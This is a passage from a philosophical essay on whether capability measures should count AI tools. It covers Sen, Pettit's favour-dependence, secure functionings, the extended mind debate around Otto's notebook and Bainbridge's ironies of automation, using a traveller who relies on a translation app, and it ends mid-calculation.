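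The traveller's unaided score of 60 measures an internal capability, built up with the help of lessons, grammar books and patient native speakers. Without everything learned with help, the traveller could do little more than a newborn baby. Writing, language and training are all acquired aids, and no adult is without them, so "unaided" always means without a specific, listed set of tools and helpers.

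This refutes the idea that an unaided score is the true one, but unaided scores are still meaningful. Heights measured from sea level are useful even though mapmakers could have measured from the sea bed. Things in c and things in x also differ in practice, whatever their origin, because the language school cannot take back its lessons the way the company can withdraw the traveller's app overnight.

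The listed set has to cover other people's equipment as well as the person's own. Sen observes that public transport may be poor where most families own cars, so a family without a car can be worse off there than it would be in a poorer country. Widespread freezer ownership can also change how shops sell food and make life harder for anyone without a freezer. What a family could do without a car therefore depends on whether everyone else keeps theirs.

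The same could happen with translation. If most foreigners use an app, clerks may lose the habit of speaking slowly, and town halls may stop employing interpreters. The traveller's unaided score could then fall from 60 to 50 even though they know as much of the language as before. An assessor should test the traveller in today's offices to find out how they would manage if only their own phone broke. Working out how AI has affected travellers in general is much more speculative, because the assessor has to imagine offices that never adapted to it.

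Unaided scores also don't register gains and losses in tasks that people can't do alone. A traveller who knows none of the language has an unaided score of zero, and it stays at zero whether the company improves the app or withdraws it and leaves the traveller unable to talk to anyone. Nobody can talk to a relative a thousand miles away without equipment, so a measure of unaided conversation would have shown no gain from the invention of the telephone and would show no loss if every telephone network closed.

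A defender of unaided measures could answer that the zero is informative because it shows that the person depends completely on the tool. It does show this, but only when compared with an aided score. An assessor can also remove fewer things. Testing the person without AI, but with a phrasebook and a willing neighbour, may give a score above zero and is probably closer to what would happen if the service ended.

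### Help that comes from other people

That willing neighbour is a helper rather than a tool, and Sen's approach needs some way of counting helpers. *External Capabilities* (Foster and Handy, 2008) uses its title term for abilities that a person has through a direct relationship with someone else. For example, a farmer with no internet connection can learn crop prices in nearby markets from a neighbour and good friend who looks them up online. People who cannot read can use a leaflet about a new clinic if someone in the household reads it to them. Immigrant parents may rely on a child who has learned the local language at school, much as the traveller relies on the app.

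Foster and Handy place these abilities in the capability set of the person who receives the help. They also point out that the friend may stop sharing and that the quality of the help depends on who gives it. Having a reader at home may help someone manage while they learn to read, or it may discourage them from ever starting, and Foster and Handy leave open which effect is larger. Other writers doubt that the approach has much room for outside help. *External Capabilities and the Limits to Social Policy* uses "external capabilities" more broadly, for capabilities that lie beyond a person's own characteristics, and places them outside the core of the approach as it stands.

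The philosopher G. A. Cohen made a related objection to Sen, which Begon (2015) sets out in full in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*. Cohen agreed with Sen that what matters is what goods do for people, but he argued that goods can benefit people who do nothing themselves. Food nourishes a baby, a drip nourishes a patient, and everyone in a town without malaria is safe from it, whether or not they helped to get rid of it. If "capability" means what people can achieve through their own activity, Sen's approach leaves out these benefits. Cohen called this picture of human life "athletic".

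If Cohen is right about Sen, the capability approach supports counting a bicycle towards a person's capability, but not an AI that acts without waiting for instructions. The app that orders the traveller's dinner unasked would not add to the traveller's capability, and a carer who knows a patient's habits well enough not to ask would not add to the patient's.

### Pettit's two conditions

Sen denied that he had meant anything athletic, and Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, defends him more fully. Pettit, a political philosopher, argues that Sen's freedom requires people's preferences to be *decisive*, meaning that what they would choose determines what happens, but does not require them to do the choosing. In one of Sen's examples, doctors withhold a treatment from an unconscious patient because the patient would have refused it, even though they think this makes recovery less likely.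 Sen also says that police who prevent street crime serve his liberty, since he does not want to be mugged, even though the police exercise the control.

Getting what one wants is not enough, because it could be luck. Pettit adds two conditions, and argues for them in similar ways.

To be free, a person must be able to get whichever option they prefer. Suppose a man will stay in prison whether he likes it or not. If having the option he happens to prefer were enough for freedom, he could free himself by coming to prefer prison. Since he can't, freedom must require that he would get out if he wanted to.

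The preference must also be decisive without depending on anyone's favour, meaning goodwill that the giver can withdraw whenever they like. Pettit imagines an oil-rich ruler who, perhaps on a whim, spends his income on his poor subjects. They get generous supplies of food, excellent teachers, subsidised helicopters and treatment in the best foreign hospitals. They may decline any of it, so their preferences are decisive whatever they happen to prefer. But they have these options only because the ruler feels like providing them, and nothing obliges him to continue. Pettit concludes that they have good prospects but lack capability, however likely the gifts are to continue. He argues that if favour were enough, people who had annoyed their masters could make themselves free by bringing themselves to flatter them.

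The parallel with the prisoner is not exact, because a man who comes to like prison still can't leave, whereas a successful flatterer gets the hospital and the helicopter and could refuse them. These options are real, though the flatterer gives up some dignity to get them and they may not last. The potentate example is therefore a good reason to record *favour-dependence*, which is having an option only as long as someone else allows it, but a weaker reason to treat the option as nonexistent.

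Sen resisted Pettit's conclusion largely for this reason. Qizilbash reports Sen's three versions of a disabled woman's life. In the first, nobody helps her and she cannot leave the house. In the second, volunteers always help her from goodwill. In the third, she has well-paid servants who must obey her. On Pettit's view, she is unfree in the first two cases. Sen thought it important to be able to say that the volunteers make her free to go out, and he seems right about that. If a measure gave her the same score with the volunteers as with no help, their organiser could not use it to see what difference they make.

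Qizilbash suggests that Sen's approach can distinguish volunteers from servants by looking at more than one functioning. If relying on goodwill damages the woman's self-respect, she can go out with either kind of help but keeps her self-respect only with servants. This would not distinguish the two cases for a woman who was content to rely on volunteers, even if she had no other way of leaving the house.

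Begon agrees with Pettit, at least when governments are deciding what to secure for people. Nobody can plan a life around goodwill that may end, and people who have to seek it do not get the respect they are due as agents. In a footnote, Begon responds to any unease about employing servants by suggesting that machines could do their work.

### A notebook, an interpreter and two kinds of AI

In this argument, Pettit wrote about rulers, husbands, employers and landlords, not notebooks or AI. What follows applies his two conditions to the traveller's tools.

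A notebook of useful phrases passes this test easily. The traveller can write down whatever they like and read it out to anyone without needing permission. Someone could steal the notebook, but they would have no legal right to it. Rain could ruin it, but that would be bad luck, not someone withdrawing permission.

Pettit's text gives more direct guidance on hired interpreters. He allows that a person's preference is still decisive when helpers act on their own guess about what the person wants, provided that they face dismissal if they guess badly. A traveller in a capital city with dozens of interpreters can dismiss one who guesses badly and hire another. In a village with only one, the traveller can't easily replace him and has to stay on good terms with him. An interpreter may also refuse to translate an insult, and then the traveller's preference is decisive only for remarks the interpreter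 is willing to translate.

An AI service run by a company resembles the potentate's gifts in one way. If the terms let the company change or end the service whenever it likes, the traveller can handle 90% of conversations only as long as the company chooses to continue the service. On Pettit's argument, the traveller still depends on the company even if it is very likely to continue.

But unlike the potentate, who does not need the people he feeds, the company needs customers. Pettit accepts that people can control a government without doing anything, for instance because it fears how they would react, or because its members would suffer from their own bad laws. A company that would lose half its users if its translations got worse is under similar pressure. However, the users have this control only as a group. One person leaving makes no difference, so a traveller who needs a rare dialect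 has little influence over the company.

An AI that can refuse requests raises a further difficulty. If it never translates threats, under a rule the company has published, the traveller's preference is not decisive over that small range of content. Most people would approve of the rule, and Pettit's condition is compatible with their view. It implies only that the traveller is not free to threaten people through the app, much as the law already forbids threats made in person.

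The traveller's position is worse if the AI decides case by case whether a user deserves help. The traveller then has a reason to sound agreeable, to give explanations nobody should have to give, and to hide any purpose the AI might dislike. The potentate's subjects behave in much the same way. One could object that a machine has no goodwill to give. In that case, the discretion belongs to the company that trained it, and the traveller depends on that company both for the service and for each answer. If the AI does have something like a will of its own, the traveller has to please both the AI and the company.

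Begon's substitution of machines for servants therefore works only if the machines have to obey. An AI that may decline is more like Sen's volunteers. An AI that always obeyed would give the traveller the most freedom in Pettit's sense, but it would do the same for a fraudster. A designer may have good reason, then, to accept some loss of user freedom, though a measure of capability should still record that loss.

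### How much dependence is acceptable?

Pettit's standard may seem impossible to meet, because everybody depends on other people. Wolff (2004), in *Disability Among Equals*, draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre to point out that we all begin life utterly dependent and many of us end it that way. In between, we all rely on the contributions of countless others. Nussbaum also regards one-sided dependence as a normal part of human life, and is concerned for carers as well as the people they look after.

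Wolff and de Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who work with them, in Britain and Israel, about what makes a life go well. Their list of functionings included "complete independence", defined as being able to do exactly as one wishes without relying on others. Only a few interviewees embraced it, including one disabled young man. Many preferred some form of autonomy, and one remarked that "everyone is dependent to some extent". Yet many of the poor named complete dependence on others as a great disadvantage, and poor people often describe it as worse than extreme poverty. These answers are consistent, because people accept relying on others in general but dislike being at the mercy of a particular person, which is the only one of the two that Pettit objects to.

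Language came up so often in these interviews that Wolff and de Shalit treated being able to communicate as a functioning in its own right, which included speaking the local language or being "verbally independent". A volunteer at a British asylum centre thought English lessons should be compulsory for refugees. With an AI translation app, a refugee could now communicate without being verbally independent. A ministry that measured only whether refugees could communicate might close the language classes, and the refugees would then depend on the app's owner for every conversation with an official.

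Favour-dependence also comes in degrees. Pettit himself says that it varies with how hard it is for others to impose their will, and that how much of it is compatible with freedom is a matter of judgement or stipulation. This weakens the case for any rule that counts the notebook fully and the AI not at all, and fits better with counting both and recording how easily someone could take each away.

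Contracts, competition and ownership can all reduce the dependence. A contract may oblige the company to give a year's notice before withdrawing the service, so the traveller is entitled to it for that year but not afterwards. Competition lets the traveller switch to another service, as with the interpreters in the capital. It helps less if every company's AI refuses the same requests, or if only one handles the language well. Ownership reduces the dependence most, because a traveller who runs a translation model on their own computer needs no one's continuing permission to use it. However, they may have to accept a weaker model and will need somebody's help to update it.

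### Options that last

Wolff and de-Shalit address the same worry with a standard of *secure functionings*, which means that people can both achieve and sustain what they are able to do. This standard applies regardless of whose favour is involved. They note in *On Fertile Functionings* that Nussbaum later adopted the idea under the name "capability security".

Sen gives the example of very poor people who collect wild honey in the forests on the edge of Bangladesh and West Bengal. The honey sells for a decent price in the city, but tigers kill fifty or more of the collectors every year. A survivor may earn as much as someone with a safe job but is clearly worse off, and an income figure would not show the difference.

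Wolff and de Shalit prefer to draw each functioning as a bar whose height shows the level and whose width shows how well the person can sustain it. They reject the more obvious correction, multiplying each level by the probability of keeping it, because the product hides a difference that people care about. Someone with a high but insecure income and someone with a lower, safer one could have the same expected income and lead very different lives. The traveller's bar for conversation might be tall and narrow with the AI, and shorter but wider without it.

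Insecurity also harms people when nothing goes wrong. They worry, spend money on precautions, and put off decisions such as whether to marry or have children. A traveller who relies on a translation app might hesitate to sign a three-year lease in a town where they could not talk to a plumber without it.

Wolff counts an opportunity as *genuine* only if it is reasonable to expect the person to take it, given what they and others would have to sacrifice. A single mother arguably has no genuine opportunity to support herself if doing so would mean taking a menial full-time job and no longer being able to see her young children to school. London and Heidari's X already rules out an app that the traveller cannot afford. Wolff's condition could also rule out one that a cleaner could afford only by skipping meals, or one that would require a patient to share their medical history with a company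 they have good reason to distrust.

A person can have either security or independence from favour without the other. When Microsoft replaced its DOS operating system with Windows, many visually impaired people who relied on screen readers could no longer work until Windows-compatible readers appeared. Wolff, who takes the case from the philosopher Anita Silvers, notes that they had been vulnerable to such a change all along, perhaps without anybody noticing. They lacked security even though nobody had taken away their screen readers or withdrawn a favour. A ruler who is certain to go on giving does provide security, but his subjects still depend on his favour. So if the traveller's app is very likely to keep working, that meets Wolff and de Shalit's concern about security but not Pettit's about dependence on favour. A phrasebook in a leaky bag meets Pettit's concern but is not secure.

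## Whether a tool can be part of the person's mind

In London and Heidari's equation, a phrasebook is one of the traveller's resources, while a grasp of the grammar is one of their personal characteristics. According to the *extended mind* thesis, objects outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind, as memories are. Some tools would then count as personal characteristics instead of resources.

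### Otto and Inga

The thesis that a tool can be part of a person's mind comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Their paper *The extended mind* (1998) starts from the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape mentally in about a second, or press a button that rotates it on the screen in about a third of a second. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that rotates the image as fast as the button does. Most people would probably call the implant's work part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job, and it is hard to see why its location outside the skull should matter.

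This reasoning leads to the *parity principle*, under which something in the world is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that, done in the head, we would call thinking without hesitation.

The best-known example applies the idea to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the address was in her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They add a twin whose body and brain are exactly like Otto's, but who once wrote down 51st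 Street by mistake and so walks there instead. They conclude that Otto and his twin have different beliefs, although only their notebooks differ.

The most common objection, according to Clark in *Memento's Revenge*, is that Otto only believes the address is in the notebook, and learns what it is when he looks. Clark replies that Inga could be described the same way, as believing that her memory holds the address and then learning it from her memory. Nobody describes Inga like that, because she uses her memory without having beliefs about it, and after long practice Otto may use his notebook just as unthinkingly. The reply depends on that practice, so it would be much weaker for someone who has just started using a notebook.

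Clark and Chalmers pick out four features that make Otto's notebook a clear case:

- *Constant use.* Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
- *Easy access.* He can get at the information without difficulty.
- *Automatic endorsement.* He believes what he reads there without checking it.
- *Past endorsement.* He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

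Clark and Chalmers are unsure about the last condition, that the person must have consciously accepted the information at some point, because people may pick up beliefs without ever doing so. Clark's later list of conditions leaves it out. Clark and Chalmers also allow that conscious experience may depend on the brain alone. Their thesis covers stored beliefs and thinking, so it doesn't imply that Otto's notebook feels anything.

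### What a drop in competence shows

Otto cannot find the museum without his notebook. Clark and Chalmers treat this kind of drop in competence as a sign that the tool is part of the thinking system, because competence would fall "just as it would if we removed part of its brain". Someone measuring how well Otto would cope without the notebook would take the same drop as a sign that he depends on it.

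The drop in performance without the tool shows dependence, but it is weaker evidence that the tool is part of the person. A surgeon operates worse when the lights go out, and nobody thinks the lamp is part of the surgeon's mind. Clark and Chalmers can exclude the lamp because they also require the person and the tool to affect each other and to jointly guide the person's behaviour. But then the case for counting a tool as part of the mind depends mostly on those further requirements, not on the drop in performance.

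A tool might also be part of someone's thinking even if they could do just as well without it. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, imagine that Inga carries a notebook like Otto's and looks up the museum's address, which she also remembers. They conclude that while she relies on the notebook, it is as much a part of her thinking as Otto's is of his, even though she could have used her memory. Yet if she left it at home, she would still find the museum. Similarly, both kidneys are part of a person's body, even though the person can manage with one.

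*AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) defines a *cognitive extender* as something external that is coupled to a person and improves their thinking, such that removing it takes away all of the improvement or more. The words "or more" cover skills that fade through disuse, like the 20 points of language that the traveller forgot during a year with the app.

If a bigger drop meant that a tool was more a part of the person, the traveller's forgetting would have made the app more a part of the traveller's mind. A defender of the thesis might accept that, since Otto's notebook matters so much because his memory is failing. But a government that wanted to protect people's capabilities would have little reason to welcome that change.

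### The pencil and the mathematician

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa mock the thesis with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of the *coupling-constitution fallacy*, the mistake of concluding that something is part of a mind merely because it interacts closely with one. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract are closely coupled to the muscle, but they are not part of it.

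Clark answers that a notebook doesn't think by itself, and neither does a single nerve cell in the brain. This answers the joke but doesn't explain why the notebook should be part of the mind when the surgeon's lamp is not. To explain that, Clark argues that what Otto retrieves from the notebook guides his reasoning and actions as a memory would. This argument rests on *functionalism*, the view that a state counts as a belief because of what it does, whatever it is made of.

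Adams and Aizawa want a "mark of the cognitive", a feature of a process that makes it thinking. They propose *non-derived content*, which is meaning that doesn't depend on convention. The ink in Otto's notebook means 53rd Street only because English speakers share certain conventions, whereas Adams and Aizawa think brain states have meaning without anybody's agreement. Clark objects that people can reason by picturing overlapping circles, where the overlap stands for shared members by convention. Adams and Aizawa reply that convention gives meaning to circles on paper, but the mental picture may get its meaning in another way. Similarly, nobody could picture a car before cars existed, but nobody had to agree on what the mental picture would mean.

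This reply seems right, but it doesn't exclude the notebook from Otto's mind. Adams and Aizawa require only that a thinking process involve some non-derived content, and Otto's brain supplies plenty of it when he reads his notes. To exclude the notebook, they would have to show that the process stops at his skin, which is the point in dispute.

They also argue from the science of memory. People recall the first and last items of a list better than those in the middle, while a notebook keeps every item equally well. Adams and Aizawa doubt that any interesting laws will cover brains together with notebooks, photo albums and electronic organisers. Clark thinks the brain's own mechanisms may turn out to be just as mixed. To show how differently brains and gadgets process information, Adams and Aizawa also noted that brains could handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive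 cars, while consumer electronics could not. AI systems now do all of these, so the examples no longer hold, although a machine might reach the same results by quite different means.

Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, accept that thinking could extend beyond the body and deny only that anyone has shown that it does so now. A device that worked enough like a brain might therefore satisfy them. Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, attributes much of the dispute to misunderstandings that hide a couple of real disagreements. One of these seems to be about functionalism, since whether someone has reason to take Otto's case seriously depends largely on whether they accept functionalism about belief.

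### Help that stays outside

Defenders of *embedded cognition*, such as the philosopher Robert Rupert, agree that thinking depends heavily on its surroundings. But, as *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains, they reject the claim that some of those surroundings are literally parts of the mind. On their view, Otto has an ordinary mind with a damaged memory and depends on his notebook.

It is hard to think of an experiment on Otto that would decide between the two views. Both predict that he will walk to 53rd Street with the notebook and not know where to go without it, so both imply the same aided and unaided scores. Clark and Chalmers argue that theirs is the simpler explanation, because otherwise every account of what Otto does has to include the notebook as an extra item. A defender of embedded cognition could answer that the extra item is needed to explain what happens when Otto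 leaves the notebook on a bus.

The views may differ more over how to treat people. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. Stealing Otto's notebook would then be more like causing a head injury than stealing a wallet. Rupert's side could also judge the theft terrible, simply because of its effect on Otto.

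In *Minds: Extended or scaffolded?*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny (2010) treats extended minds as limiting cases of *scaffolding*, by which he means the tools and stores of information that people build around themselves to support intelligent action. He considers the extended mind picture "not false" but less helpful than the scaffolding one. Otto's notebook is an extreme case because it is very reliable, fits him closely and has no other users. A library has many users and outlives them. A commercial AI falls in between, since it may store one person's preferences while other people use the same model. The scaffolding view has an advantage for measurement because an assessor can record how reliable a tool is and how many people share it without first deciding whether it is part of the person's mind.

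Sterelny also worries about deception. The parts of a body evolved to work together, so the signals between them seldom need checking. But other people can tamper with a notebook, and sensible people guard against deception in shared spaces. Clark replies that people often don't. They miss large changes to the scene in a film clip while they attend to something else, and stage magicians depend on similar lapses. Parsell (2005), in *The cognitive cost of extending an evolutionary mind into the environment*, finds Sterelny's challenge persuasive. Clark is right that people trust their surroundings without checking, which is all that automatic endorsement requires. But this means a tool can qualify as part of someone's mind partly because that person is careless.

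### An AI in place of the notebook

Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail several of their conditions unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, good with them and trusting. That exception now covers a great many people. Clark later ruled out searching Google on a phone because people don't automatically believe what they find. A translation AI does better or worse depending on who is using it:

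| Condition | Otto's notebook | Translation AI, for a user who knows some of the language | Translation AI, for a user who knows none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Easy access | Yes | While the phone works | While the phone works |
| Automatic endorsement | Yes | No, the user catches mistakes | Yes, the user cannot check |
| Past endorsement | Yes | No | No |

The AI is most like Otto's notebook for a traveller who knows none of the language. This is awkward, because a traveller who knows some of it probably gets more out of the AI by not trusting it everywhere. Hernández-Orallo and Vold use translation as an example of extension, and their user knows a little of the languages, handles some passages alone and corrects translations that make no sense. They expect the user and the machine together to do much better than either could alone. Yet this user does not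 trust every translation, and so fails a condition that Clark regards as necessary.

Easy access may also make people less careful. *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* reviews arguments that AI's constant availability and immediate answers encourage *automation bias*, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It also cites work in which AI supported deeper thinking by giving feedback and comparing options. The same product might therefore meet the endorsement condition for one student and fail it for another.

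AI most clearly fails the condition of past endorsement, because it writes sentences its user has never seen. Clark drops this condition, but the remaining ones then imply that someone who trusts an AI completely and can consult it within a second already believes every answer it would give, including the tram timetable of a city they have never heard of. Terry Dartnall put a similar case to Clark, about a chip in his head that held a treatise on nuclear physics. Surely the chip wouldn't mean that he knew nuclear physics. Clark answered that people who learn a Latin text by rote without understanding it also gain knowledge of a kind. That is fair, but unlike the AI user, they have read the text.

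An AI that only stored and retrieved its user's own notes would meet all four conditions, because it would do the same job as Otto's notebook, with a better index. The traveller's saved addresses could then be part of their mind, even if the app's new translations were not.

One could object that these are conditions for beliefs, and that translating is more like rotating a shape in Tetris. The parity principle would then apply directly, and the app would pass easily, since everyone would call it thinking if the traveller translated the sentence in their head. Hernández-Orallo and Vold note that the principle gives no guidance when a tool does something no brain could do, but many people can translate. The app is still hard to count as part of the traveller's mind because it does so much of the translating itself.

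### When the tool does the work

Critics used to object that external tools did too little to count as part of the mind. Keith Butler argued that a notebook cannot be part of the thinker because the brain always makes the final decision about what a person does. Clark replied that a person's stored memories don't make decisions either, and that if only the final decision-maker counted as the mind, the mind might shrink to the frontal lobes. With AI, critics now object that the tool does too much.

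Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the usual conditions for counting a tool as part of the mind assume that a person's surroundings generate nothing of their own. A potter and a lump of clay both shape the pot, but only the potter has a purpose. They suggest that generative AI is like clay that anticipates the potter's hands and begins to shape itself. They also describe a smart tennis racket that adjusts the player's movements. When a person stops noticing a tool and simply acts through it, philosophers often take this as a sign that the tool is integrated. The player may stop noticing this racket even though it produces part of the stroke.

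They call this kind of thinking *midtended*, a word from Barandiaran and Almendros's *Transforming Agency* (2024), to place it between what a person intends from within and what a person does through an external tool. They consider it closer to thinking with another person than to using a notebook. In their opening example, a speaker at a conference cannot find the word to describe a French philosopher's prose. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker accepts it gratefully because it is the word the speaker had wanted. An AI could now make the same suggestion.

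Whether the finished sentence shows the speaker's ability depends largely on whether they would have rejected a bad suggestion. A speaker who would have turned down "lucid" has an opinion and can recognise the word for it, while one who would have accepted any suggestion has contributed very little. An assessor could test this by mixing wrong suggestions with right ones, and would learn more about the speaker that way than from the finished sentence.

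Hernández-Orallo and Vold distinguish extending a person's mind from outsourcing work by how closely the person and the AI work together. A user who hands an AI a whole novel to translate has outsourced the job, but if the user works through the text with the AI and corrects it as they go, the AI extends the user. Nyholm (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, reports that Vold thinks the idea of extension makes less sense the more independently an AI works, and that Chalmers has suggested ChatGPT may work too independently to extend its user's mind.

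A score like the traveller's 90 can't be used to tell whether a tool is part of the person's mind. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* contrasts the extended mind with *distributed cognition*, an approach that studies how people and tools divide mental work without treating it all as one person's. Someone who thinks the app is part of the traveller's mind would credit the traveller with the 90, while someone who thinks in terms of distributed cognition would credit the traveller and the app together. Both would expect the same number of conversations to succeed.

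It may help to ask who starts the process of consulting a tool. Smart and colleagues raise this question about Digital Andy, a language model they built to answer questions about Clark's philosophy. An app takes each question, finds relevant passages in 58 of Clark's publications and gives them to the model, so the publications seem to serve as the model's notebook. But Otto opens his notebook himself, whereas the app starts the search for the model. Smart and colleagues conclude, though not unanimously, that the model doesn't qualify as an extended system, and remark that one could as easily see the model as part of the app. Many models now start their own searches, which would avoid this problem.

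A person can be either the user in that arrangement or the part being used. A traveller who types a sentence into the app starts the process and uses the result. A courier whom an AI sends from door to door does not start the process, and is arguably more a part of the AI's system than the AI is of the courier's. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* allows that a machine's thinking could extend into people, contrary to Clark's view that the human organism remains "the core and currently the most active element", though Clark's use of "currently" leaves open that this may change.

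Nyholm's main example is a man in much the same position as the courier. In 2016 the computer program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. An employee of DeepMind, the company that built AlphaGo, placed the stones on the board, following the program's output. Did he gain the ability to beat Lee Sedol? Nyholm is willing to say that such a person behaves with a kind of artificial intelligence, but he doubts that the person deserves credit for the victories. He and several co-authors have similarly argued that getting an impressive result by typing a prompt shows neither a particular talent nor any special effort.

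This doubt matters for only one of the traveller's four scores. With AlphaGo, the employee could win those games, and that is his aided capability, whether or not he deserves praise. But he added almost nothing to AlphaGo, since anyone able to place a stone could have replaced him. Prompting may be different. If some people reliably get better work than others from the same AI, they are adding something. An examiner can measure this by giving everyone the same system and comparing the results, but can't infer it from one impressive essay.

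### From minds to measures

Suppose that, for all these doubts, some AI is part of somebody's mind. A defender of aided scores could then argue as follows:

1. The tool is part of the person's mind.
2. A measure of a person's capability should count all parts of that person.
3. So the measure should count the tool.

An AI that changes without notice casts doubt on the first step. Suppose a company replaces its translation model overnight. The reasoning about Otto's twin implies that the traveller wakes up with a different mind, although nothing in their head has changed. Clark and Chalmers discuss a similar case, in which someone has tampered with Otto's notebook, but they leave open whether he believes the new entries. Change alone doesn't rule out the AI as part of the mind because, as Clark accepts, ordinary memories also change without people noticing. But Otto trusts his notebook because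 he wrote it, whereas the traveller trusts the app because of a year's experience with the old model. Until the traveller has experience with the new one, it is more like a stranger's notebook than Otto's.

It matters less that the AI serves millions of people. Clark argues that his memories would still be his if somebody else could access them, and the same would go for a shared tool. Sharing becomes a problem when a statistician adds up people's scores. If a million travellers share one model, their combined score counts it a million times. Brains mostly fail one at a time, but a single outage could lower every traveller's score from 90 to 60 in the same minute.

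The second step has a more basic fault, because whether something is part of a person does not settle whether a test should include it. Opticians cover a patient's left eye to test the right one, though both are parts of the patient. Testing a part separately is the usual way to find a weakness that the other parts are hiding. A memory clinic that wants to know how far Otto's disease has advanced has to test him without his notebook, even if its doctors agree with Clark and Chalmers that the notebook is part of his mind. A measure can also count things that are plainly not parts of the person. WHO's ICF performance score includes a man's cane and his street, and it does not depend on a theory of what is part of him.

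The second step does hold for a narrower purpose. If an assessor wants to know what the whole person can do in ordinary life, leaving out a part that will be there gives the wrong answer. But for that purpose Sen's approach already counts the tool as a resource, so the assessor gets the same total whether or not the tool is part of the person.

Supporters of extension may also need unaided scores. Hernández-Orallo and Vold recommend that developers build AI extenders that people can remove without being disabled. By their definition, a user who removes an extender loses its benefit, so they must mean that the user should not end up much worse off than before they started using it. Checking this requires taking the extender away and testing the person.

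The thesis does affect how an assessor should regard that test. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, testing him without it is like sedating him and then testing his memory. There may be good medical reasons to test him without the notebook, but the clinic should keep the test short and should not describe the result as what Otto is really like.

### Brains fail too

Many people would still exclude tools because they can break or go missing. In a version of this objection that Clark and Chalmers call the Naked Mind, a person's real mind is the package of abilities they can take anywhere. Clark and Chalmers reply that the brain's abilities come and go as well. Inga's beliefs are out of use while she sleeps, she might drink too much, and a surgeon might tamper with her memory, yet nobody says that she never had a belief about the museum's address. Otto can't read his notebook in the shower,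 but he seldom needs the address there, and Clark and Chalmers require only that the information be available when the person is likely to need it.

This argument successfully answers the claim that a fragile thing cannot be part of a person. A stroke can suddenly take away someone's speech, but their speech was just as much theirs before it. Anyone who excluded the translation app merely because it might fail would have to exclude much of the brain for the same reason.

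The reply does not show that brains and tools fail equally often, or that their failures are equally bad. Sleep comes at roughly predictable times and ends by itself. A stroke may do permanent damage, though some patients recover part of their speech. An app may be down for ten minutes, or its owner may withdraw it for good. A tool can also be more reliable than the brain. Because Otto has Alzheimer's disease, his notebook is already more dependable than his memory, and he can leave a photocopy of the notebook with his sister as a backup.

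Clark and Chalmers also grant that the Naked Mind, the portable package of brain and body, is "of interest in its own right", which is enough to justify measuring it. But they deny that it is the whole mind.

Their conditions set a threshold. A notebook that Otto can consult nine times out of ten and one that he can consult 999 times out of a thousand might both meet it, and the thesis then treats them alike. If the thesis is true, it determines what is part of Otto, but not how easily he could lose each part. A doctor who is convinced that the notebook is part of Otto's mind should still ask whether he keeps a copy.

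## What the failure of a tool implies for the measure

Otto's doctor should ask about a copy because notebooks get lost. The traveller has more to lose than Otto, whose memory was failing before he bought the notebook. Having forgotten part of the language since installing the translation app, the traveller does worse when it fails than if they had never installed it. This is the main argument for measuring what people can do without their tools:

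1. Tools sometimes fail.
2. When a tool fails, its user has only their fallback capability.
3. Relying on a tool can lower fallback capability, because skills fade without practice.
4. A score for aided capability stays the same when fallback capability drops.
5. So anyone who records only aided capability misses a real loss.

Tools fail. Skills fade at different rates, and someone who hasn't cycled for ten years, for example, can usually still ride a bicycle. It is harder to say how much the loss of a skill matters, because that depends on how often the tool fails and what its user is doing at the time.

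### Operators who only watch

The argument comes from industrial engineering. By the early 1980s, computers were running chemical plants and flying airliners much of the time, while people watched and took over when something went wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this arrangement weakens the skills people need to take over.

An experienced operator can change a plant's output with a few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. A novice overshoots and overcorrects, so the output swings above and below the target. Bainbridge pointed out that an expert who has spent a long time watching a computer do the work may have become a novice again. The expert also takes over when the plant is already malfunctioning, and so needs more skill than on an ordinary shift.

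They also lack recent information. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive a quarter of an hour or more before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators who take over when a computer suddenly fails don't get that time. Similarly, if the app fails halfway through a conversation about a lease, the traveller must start speaking while still working out what the landlord has already agreed to. Fallback capability can therefore be lower than the score from a quiet test without the app, even in the same week. To measure it, an assessor would have to cut the app off mid-conversation and without warning.

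Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in. The traveller would stay in practice if the app failed in one conversation in nine, but not if it failed in one in a thousand. Improving the tool can therefore lower its user's fallback capability.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so training for those has to teach general strategies. Some failures happen within seconds, too fast for even a skilled operator to respond. For those, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, and thought engineers who couldn't provide one should not build the plant if the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

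### The price of a rare failure

Let *A* be what a person can do when the tool works, *U* what they can do when it fails, and *q* the tool's availability. Their expected capability, averaged over both situations, is

E = qA + (1 − q)U

The traveller's unaided score had dropped from 60% to 40% after a year. Suppose the traveller goes on relying on the app for several more years, until the unaided score is 20%, while the aided score stays at 95%. With an availability of 99%, the calculation is:

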